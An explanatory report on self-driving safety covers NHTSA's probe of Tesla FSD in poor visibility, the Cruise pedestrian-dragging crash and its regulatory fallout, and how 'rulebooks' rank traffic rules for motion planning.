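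Tesla has not made its reasons public. The alert may have appeared too often when nothing was wrong, which is a problem for any warning system. A visibility detector typically scores how bad the images are at each moment of driving and issues an alert when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous moments but produces more false alarms.

The invented figures below cover 10,000 minutes of driving. The cameras detect too little in 100 of those minutes and work well enough in the other 9,900.

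| Cut-off | Dangerous minutes with an alert | Dangerous minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% |

With the low cut-off, the software misses almost nothing, but ten out of every eleven alerts are false. It wrongly flags only a tenth of the good minutes, but there are far more good minutes than bad ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore such alerts. With the high cut-off, they have reason to trust the alerts, but none appears in 30 of the 100 minutes when they need one.

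False alarms can also be dangerous. If the car slows down whenever the detector reports fog, a false alarm on a clear motorway can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA asked Tesla to identify every change it had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking or slowing linked to visibility, and to say whether any of them made FSD miss more real cases of poor visibility. For two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked for the cut-offs and the four counts behind the table: correct alerts, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences.

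Waiting for more evidence involves a similar trade-off. Software that requires a second of poor images before issuing an alert will ignore a brief flash of sun between trees, but a car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres in that second.

A designer can soften the trade-off by using two alerts, with a quiet yellow message at the low cut-off and a chime at the high one. The yellow message is defensible if a louder warning follows when visibility gets worse. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list all its visibility alerts, what triggers each one and whether a driver can suppress it. To get better at telling fog from a clear road, the car needs a better detector or information from another kind of sensor. Changing the cut-off or the sound does not improve detection.

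### The argument over cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave one of his two reasons for doing without radar in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*: "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the amount of useful information relative to error.

A motorway bridge illustrates his point. The camera shows a clear road underneath, while the radar picks up a strong echo from the steel and may place it in the car's path. The software must then either brake or disregard the radar. If the camera is right in nearly all such conflicts, giving weight to the radar makes the car drive worse on average.

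Musk also argues that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. This is a fair argument that images contain enough information for driving in clear conditions, but it is much weaker for fog, in which people also crash. Careful drivers manage in fog by noticing how little they can see and slowing down, and NHTSA suspects that FSD lacks the ability to notice when visibility is poor.

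The reply to Musk is that different sensors fail under different conditions. Radar works well in glare, fog and dust. Lidar also works well in glare, but fog and dust affect it more, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's abilities when it says that low visibility has little effect on it. Radar is therefore the more useful addition for the conditions in these crashes.

Musk could be right about the average and still be wrong to remove the radar. A radar that occasionally causes needless braking on clear days might also be the only sensor to detect a lorry in a dust cloud. It does not have to be very accurate to help detect when a sensor is degraded. If the radar shows a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down and alert the driver without working out which. Tesla would have to tolerate some false alarms from bridges.

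Nobody knows how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Radar is good at tracking a moving vehicle ahead, so it might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of one. It is less clear whether it would have helped in the Arizona death, because a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a vehicle. If Tesla added radar, it would also have to train its software to cope with poor images, because Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed that a detector trained on two types of sensor can fail almost completely when it loses one.

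快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based largely on Electrek's coverage, relays earlier reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He reportedly conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no radar on the market was good enough. If this second-hand account is correct, his objection was to the radars available at the time, and better ones have since become common.

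During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The agency has asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind it. The document is not public, so its title is weak evidence. It could describe crashes that radar would have prevented, or it could be one engineer's case for a design that Tesla tested and rejected for good reasons.

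Two other requests in the same letter could do more to settle the dispute. One is for any tests of the system in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and the other is for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show how fast a Tesla can safely go in each condition. If fog cut the range to 40 metres, for example, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay would have to stay below about 14 m/s (51 km/h) to stop in time.

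The answers also matter for Tesla's robotaxis. With no driver to alert, the software has to respond to fog itself, by slowing down or finding somewhere to stop. NHTSA cited the visibility investigation in May 2025 when it asked Tesla how it planned to evaluate the robotaxis it was about to launch in Austin, Texas.

### What Tesla has answered

NHTSA's letter contained 24 requests, including some about Tesla's marketing and its checks on driver attention, with answers due by 12 August 2026. Failing to answer fully can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

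A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests. NHTSA agreed the next day and set a new date of 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight covered much of the most important evidence: the "Radar Saves Us" material, photon counting, the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false braking. The original deadline still applied to the other sixteen, including those about the four intervals and the yellow alert.

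Both dates have passed, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published any of the answers. Tesla's earlier responses suggest that much of the material will stay confidential. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one response, so no public version exists. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold marked data on 22 reported incidents. In a 2026 letter with the same title, it made the same request for eight incidents and argued that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works and how it investigates incidents.

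An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla does not appear to have issued a recall over the visibility problem. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the case, in a timeline compiled after a crash in mid-October.

If there is a recall, the most likely remedy is another software update, according to Jalopnik. NHTSA could in theory have Tesla switch the radar back on in older cars, but that wouldn't help cars built without it. The agency aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which gives it until September 2027.

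## Cruise: a fallback manoeuvre that injured a pedestrian, and GM's return to driver assistance

Unlike a Tesla running FSD, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its software has to choose the fallback manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

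Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise (2024), which released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both working for Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and read them more critically.

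### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

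| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph (24 km/h) |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
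| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
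| +5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest with her legs under a rear wheel | 0 |

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second between the two movements. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The Nissan's driver fled.

### Missed chances to brake

The Cruise car had been tracking the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before it got there, so the car kept accelerating while she crossed in front of it. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise protect them.

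The next error was in prediction. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the paths its software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. When the Nissan hit her, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, the Cruise car did not slow down.

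The woman tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and the Cruise software could no longer follow her reliably. It eventually braked because it detected an object in the road ahead, but it did not recognise the object as the pedestrian it had been tracking.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it began braking half a second later. A human driver would typically have needed more than a second just to react, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

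That is a fair defence if the reaction time is measured from when she landed. But Exponent also suggests that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 7.9 m/s and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Braking at 6 m/s², it would have stopped in just over 5 metres once the brakes took hold. Exponent allows a human 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available, but software can react much faster.

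### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the impact seemed. A serious frontal collision with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop. The software classified this collision as a side collision, which called for the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane.

The software made the mistake because it located the impact using the positions of tracked objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

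A map error made this worse. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so the left front wheel spun and the left rear wheel got out of step with the others. The software responded to this mismatch by stopping the car, which ended the dragging. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Koopman.

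Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The weakness was in the design, which is the kind of problem that ISO 21448 covers. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect its choice of manoeuvre. However, the software made no similar allowance for errors in the object's position.

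### When staying put is safer

Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, but it relies on the car detecting its surroundings accurately. This car had just hit a person it had lost track of, which was a reason to doubt that it was doing so.

Cruise's software moved the car without first locating the person it had hit. If it had treated the unchecked space under the car as occupied, as the Keio software does with blind areas, the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman similarly recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath.

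A remote assistant might also have prevented the dragging. Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help, as the Clausthal parcel van waits for its operator. But the assistants would have needed a clear view, and their video was slightly delayed.

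A car that waits in its lane can block traffic, as stranded Cruise taxis had already done in San Francisco, where they also obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly. Waiting a few more seconds would have added little danger on a street with a 25 mph limit. On a motorway, another vehicle might hit a stationary car in that time, but even there the possibility that somebody is under the car is a strong reason not to move it.

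### A recall for the second movement

Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should have stayed still. The company says its updated collision-detection software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but the report does not explain what determines whether the updated software pulls the car over.

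Cruise installed the update in test cars with human drivers and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before it returned to the road. The recall addressed only the second movement. It did not change how the cars approached pedestrians or require them to anticipate a collision in the next lane. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

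### What Cruise did not tell regulators

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer wrote in an internal message that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. At a later meeting the video played properly, and San Francisco officials noticed and asked about the dragging.

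The state regulator's account is more damaging to Cruise. California DMV (2023) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave both safety and misrepresentation as grounds. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

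Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but its written reports, filed one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission carries more weight than the firm's conclusion. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years in return for a deferred prosecution. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

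After the incident, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Why GM stopped funding robotaxis

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and combine the unit's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

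Paul Jacobson, the chief financial officer, told investors on a call that GM had already put $10 billion into the business and would have had to add a lot more, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The company had talked to outside investors but found no arrangement that served its shareholders. Mary Barra, the chief executive, also made a commercial case for the new plan, saying that people love driving their own cars but not in every situation.

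GM's return to driver assistance is evidence about the cost of running robotaxis. It offers little evidence about whether a driver should stay in charge, because GM did not argue that a supervised car is safer than a driverless one. Toyota and researchers at MIT have made the engineering case for keeping the driver.

The crash still made the business harder to justify. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road while Waymo was expanding, and GM kept funding a service that earned almost nothing. But the finances might have been poor even without the crash. Richard Bishop, a consultant quoted by Fortune (2024), thought Cruise could have built a large fleet and brought in revenue but was a long way from making a meaningful profit for GM. GM's public statements do not show how much the crash contributed to its decision to return to driver assistance.

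Ford had made a similar choice two years earlier, in October 2022, a year before the Cruise crash. Argo AI, a driverless-car developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed that month, and Ford moved its spending towards driver assistance. Ford's decision was also based on time and money: it said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

### GM and Mercedes on eyes-off driving

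GM is still working towards automation, but now by building on driver assistance. Its main driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera checks that they are watching. GM plans to follow it with a Level 3 "eyes-off" system in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Hurd (2025), in *Cadillac Will Have You Watching Movies Behind the Wheel by 2028*, reports that GM is drawing on Cruise's technology and five million driverless miles.

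GM is still developing the eyes-off system. In March 2026 it was about to start testing 200 cars on motorways in California and Michigan, each with a test driver, according to EcoloAuto's *General Motors commencera à tester sa technologie d'aide à la conduite*. In October, 이's *GM, 2028년 고속도로 자율주행 도입…SUV·픽업트럭까지 확대* reported that GM was testing pre-production vehicles on closed courses and that the 2028 date had not changed. GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, said the eventual aim is a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere (La Opinión, *Cadillac estrenará la IA de GM y el Escalade IQ tendrá autonomía*, 2026).

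Mercedes, whose Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system for limited motorway conditions, has moved in the opposite direction from GM. Kiến Thức's *GM sắp có công nghệ chạy ôtô cao tốc*, a Vietnamese report from October 2026, says that Mercedes and BMW both offered Level 3 driving in the United States, then shifted their focus back to systems whose drivers must watch the road. It cites high costs and limited demand. The market was small partly because few states allowed eyes-off driving. Only California and Nevada did when GM announced its system in October 2025, according to Hurd.

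GM is therefore preparing to enter a market that two competitors found unattractive. Its engineers will also face some of Cruise's problems. If the person in the driver's seat does not respond to a takeover request, the car must still stop somewhere, and its software must check whether the way there is clear.

### The Cybercab and the firms still removing the driver

Some carmakers have moved away from full autonomy, but the industry as a whole has not. Ford and GM gave up robotaxi programmes, and Mercedes and BMW retreated from eyes-off driving in the US. Meanwhile, Waymo, which cites its crash record as evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, expanded its driverless service. Hyundai has continued to back Motional, and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won federal permission in July 2026 to begin limited commercial service in vehicles without a steering wheel.

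Tesla still sells supervised FSD, but on 3 September 2026 it also began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry, AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles covered at about 1,000, although Tesla launched the service with only a few. State records the next morning showed 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

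The inquiry concerns whether the car is legal to sell and operate. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. One of those standards requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. Zoox obtained an exemption for this kind of conflict, but exemptions limit a manufacturer to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla has no exemption and certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla did so by deciding that some standards do not apply.

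Later in September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by the end of the month, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). Some concern manual controls that Tesla may have attached temporarily when it certified the car. Tesla has answered, but the public version of its response contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA has meanwhile proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for self-driving cars, so the legal objection may eventually disappear.

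Changing that rule would not settle whether the Cybercab drives safely. The Cruise car was built on a Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary production car, but a brake pedal can't protect a pedestrian if nobody is in the driver's seat. Leaving out the controls does remove a safeguard, though. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. A safety driver in a Cybercab without its temporary controls would have no brake pedal.

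## Rulebooks: ranking traffic rules so that a car knows which to break

A driverless car can get stuck even when all its sensors work. If a lorry has broken down in its lane beside a solid centre line, the only way past may be illegal. With a rulebook, programmers rank the rules by importance in advance, and the car compares its possible paths by how badly each one violates the most important rules. This spares the programmers from writing a separate exception for broken-down lorries, fallen trees, flooded lanes and every other obstacle, a list they would never finish.

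Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) set out the rulebook method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a developer owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

### Rules that measure how bad a violation is

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives a number r(x) to every possible outcome x, where an outcome is the movement of the car and everyone around it over some period. The number is zero if the car complies fully and higher for worse violations.

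Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to explain why a rule should measure how badly it is broken. A yes-or-no rule would give the same score to 46 km/h and 90 km/h, so a car that had to break the limit would have no reason to break it only slightly. A better measure is the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. By the second measure, four seconds above the limit with a peak of 50 km/h scores 20, and four seconds with a peak of 65 km/h scores 80. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which gives the car a reason to keep braking even when it can't avoid hitting someone.

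No outcome is forbidden outright. If every option is terrible, the car still has to choose the least bad one.

### From ranked rules to ranked paths

The simplest rulebook ranks all its rules from top to bottom. The software compares two paths on the top rule, and if their scores differ, it chooses the path with the lower score, regardless of the other rules. If the scores are equal, it moves to the next rule. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

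A rulebook does not have to rank everything. As *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts it, two rules can be comparable (one outranks the other), equivalent or incomparable. Censi and colleagues therefore needed a more general definition. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule r that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule r′ that x violates less:

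r(x) > r(y) ⇒ there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may be worse than y in some respect only if it is better in a more important one. If neither path is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves the choice open.

In one example, a car approaches an obstacle. It can stop behind the obstacle, pass too close to it without leaving the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer route. The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule on path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one. The rulebook does not rank passing too close against crossing the boundary, because each is better on one of the two middle rules.

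### Why some rules stay unranked

Leaving that choice open is deliberate. A regulator could fix only the priorities it cares about and let manufacturers settle the rest, or several countries could share a basic rulebook and add their own local rules. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for filling in the gaps:

- Priority refinement ranks one rule above another where the order was open. If lane keeping goes above clearance, the car passes close to the obstacle. If clearance goes on top, it crosses the boundary.
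- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They proved that none of these operations can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A manufacturer can therefore add a comfort rule at the bottom without undoing the regulator's decisions, but this is not guaranteed for a rule added higher up.

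The car has to choose one path, so nuTonomy's developers settled the undecided rankings until they had a complete order. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) extended rulebooks with a structure in which any two rules can be compared, and scored every violation from 0 to 1.

The rulebook in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including the rule against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups.

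### A lorry, a cyclist and a solid line

In this invented example, a lorry has broken down in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line. The gap on the kerb side is just wide enough for the car, but a cyclist is standing there. The oncoming lane is empty. The planning software looks 20 seconds ahead and compares three options using four rules, with the most important on the left.

| Option | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Clearance to people (metres short of 1.5 m) | Solid line (seconds across it) | Progress (seconds lost) |
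|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

All three options tie on collisions. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past and the solid-line rule eliminates crossing, which leaves waiting. The 20-second delay doesn't affect the decision, and neither would a delay of 2,000 seconds. The software makes the same comparison each time it replans, so the car waits until somebody moves the lorry.

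Leaving the solid-line and progress rules unranked against each other would not solve the problem, because the developers would then have to decide whether the car should wait or cross the line. Squeezing past would still rank below both.

### Getting the car moving again

Ranking progress above the solid line would make the car cross in this case, because crossing costs it 5 seconds instead of 20, but the car would also cross to save one second behind a slow tractor or to get past a queue at a red light. If progress outranked every road rule, the car would even drive past a stopped school bus.

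In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank progress above lane keeping in their example of a broken-down vehicle, but they sort each rule's scores into intervals and treat all scores in an interval as equal. If the intervals for delay are wide enough, saving one second usually makes no difference, while saving a minute does. Intervals also correct an oversensitivity in strict rankings, in which a score of 3.005 on an important rule beats 3.006 however bad the consequences for lower-ranked rules. The drawback is that the car sometimes accepts a slightly worse violation of an important rule, though they found that this error shrinks as the intervals get narrower.

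Another solution is a waiting-time threshold, above which delay counts as a serious violation. The developers add a "blocked" rule B, ranked below clearance but above the solid line:

B(x) = max(0, W + d(x) − 60)

Here W is the time the car has already waited and d(x) is the further delay from option x, both in seconds.

| Already waited | B if the car waits | B if it crosses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
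| 0 s | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 30 s | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 45 s | 5 | 0 | Cross |
| 60 s | 20 | 5 | Cross |

The car crosses after just over 40 seconds because the software can then predict that it will pass the 60-second threshold. It never squeezes past the cyclist, because clearance still outranks B. If a vehicle is coming the other way, crossing would violate the collision rule, so the car keeps waiting for a gap.

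The threshold could wrongly allow a car to pull out into the oncoming lane after a minute in a traffic jam or at a level crossing. The rule should therefore count only the time spent behind obstacles that are not going to move, and the perception software has to identify them.

The software also has to carry W over from one plan to the next. If it planned only three seconds ahead and kept no count, it would never predict more than three seconds of delay. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in overtaking. A car passing a long lorry obeys every rule until it gets close to a no-overtaking sign. If the planner detects the conflict only then, the car may not have room to finish overtaking or drop back, even if the rules are ranked correctly.

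The car could also seek approval before it breaks a rule. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve deliberate violations, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused. Asking a remote assistant would work for a broken-down lorry, where there is time to look, but not for a cyclist who falls in front of the car. For the lorry, the threshold combined with a remote check is the best of these solutions, because the car gets moving without crossing the line for every small delay.

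### Why not just add up the costs?

Many planners use a weighted sum instead of a ranking. They multiply each violation by a weight, add up the results and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose the weights are 100 for each metre of missing clearance, 20 for each second across the line and 1 for each second lost. In the example, the total is 20 for waiting, 103 for squeezing past and 125 for crossing, so the car waits.

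A weighted sum does not leave the car stuck forever, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing. But if the software expects the lorry to stay for 110 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 110, and passing half a metre from the cyclist now has the lowest penalty. The delay has outweighed a serious danger to a person, which no delay could do under the ranking.

Reducing the weight of the solid line to 10 would solve this case, since crossing would then carry a penalty of only 65. But another case might need different weights, and Halder and colleagues cite this dependence on the scenario as a main drawback of the method.

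Weights can reproduce a ranking exactly if each rule has a limited number of possible scores. In Halder and colleagues' example, the total is 32 times the collision score plus 4 times the progress score plus the lane score. Progress scores go up to 6 and lane scores up to 3, so together they add at most 27, which is less than the 32 added by one collision. The best path goes around the broken-down vehicle, returns to the lane and scores 5. A path that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

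Gerdes and Thornton (2016), two Stanford engineers, examined a similar blocked lane in a chapter of the handbook *Autonomes Fahren*. They distinguish hard constraints, which the planner may never violate, from soft constraints, which it may violate for a penalty. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and cannot continue, and it adds to the obstacle for the traffic behind. If they are soft, the car can go around. Unlike a hard constraint, a highly ranked rule can still be broken for something more important, so the rulebook in the lorry example would let the car cross the solid line to avoid a child.

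Soft constraints don't determine how far a car should cross a line. In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton points out that a car could cross a double line as little as possible, but it would then pass very close to the obstacle, which would be unpleasant for the passenger on that side. It could also cross further and give the obstacle more room. Her dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with a real vehicle on such a road.

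Stanford HAI's later article, *Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars*, is stricter and says a driverless car should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. Taken literally, this would keep the car behind the lorry, because the car has already avoided a collision by stopping. The law may be more lenient in some places.

### Ranked planners in simulation

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a planner built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts driving rules into four tiers, in descending priority: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The planner uses a weighted sum, with weights of 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. These weights favour the more important rules but do not guarantee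 that they take priority.

The team ran the planner in simulation on 150 complex traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and compared it with the original human drivers and two other planners. For each of 16 safety and traffic rules, they measured the share of time without a violation.

| Driver | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 93.7% |
| Torc's planner | 93.6% |
| Simple planner that follows the route and the vehicle ahead | 91.8% |
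| Planner that generates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 91.5% |

Moments when a rule does not apply count as compliance, so the differences between the percentages matter more than the percentages themselves. The best evidence for ranking comes from another test, in which the team gave all four tiers the same weight. The planner then trailed the human drivers by 0.91 percentage points, up from 0.04. When the team raised every weight to 100 million, the gap was 1.03 points, so the gain came from the differences in weight between the tiers and not from heavy penalties alone.

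The planner's compliance with the rule against driving onto non-traversable surfaces was 2.9 points lower than the human drivers', and its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower. Improvements elsewhere, such as a longer following distance, made up for these losses in the average. Rulebooks are meant to prevent this kind of trade-off. The planner also had no specific rules for stop signs or for yielding at crosswalks.

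Halder and colleagues tested 12 ranked rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Their baseline, which optimised the rules one at a time starting with the most important, found no usable path in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, both methods found paths of nearly the same quality, but the baseline took 4.9 seconds on average and the new method 0.38 seconds. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2-second steps in which the simulated car moves. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tackles the same computing problem with a different optimisation method.

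These experiments show that software can follow a ranking reasonably well and that Halder and colleagues' method makes it much faster. They don't show whether the ranking is right or how often a real car would get stuck.

### Turning the Highway Code into numbers

Collision speed is easy to measure, but much of traffic law is vaguer. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the UK Highway Code into logic, separates the rules marked "MUST", which have the force of law, from the many that describe what a good driver does. Rule 171 tells drivers at a junction to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. To measure compliance with it, somebody has to decide how many seconds make a gap safe and whether that number changes in rain.

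*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this for the Code's rule on following distance. It multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. Suppose the basic distance is 50 metres, a wet road has a factor of 2 and fog has a factor of 1.5. On a wet road, the car should then keep 100 metres away with or without fog, because only the largest factor counts. A careful driver would probably leave more room in the fog.

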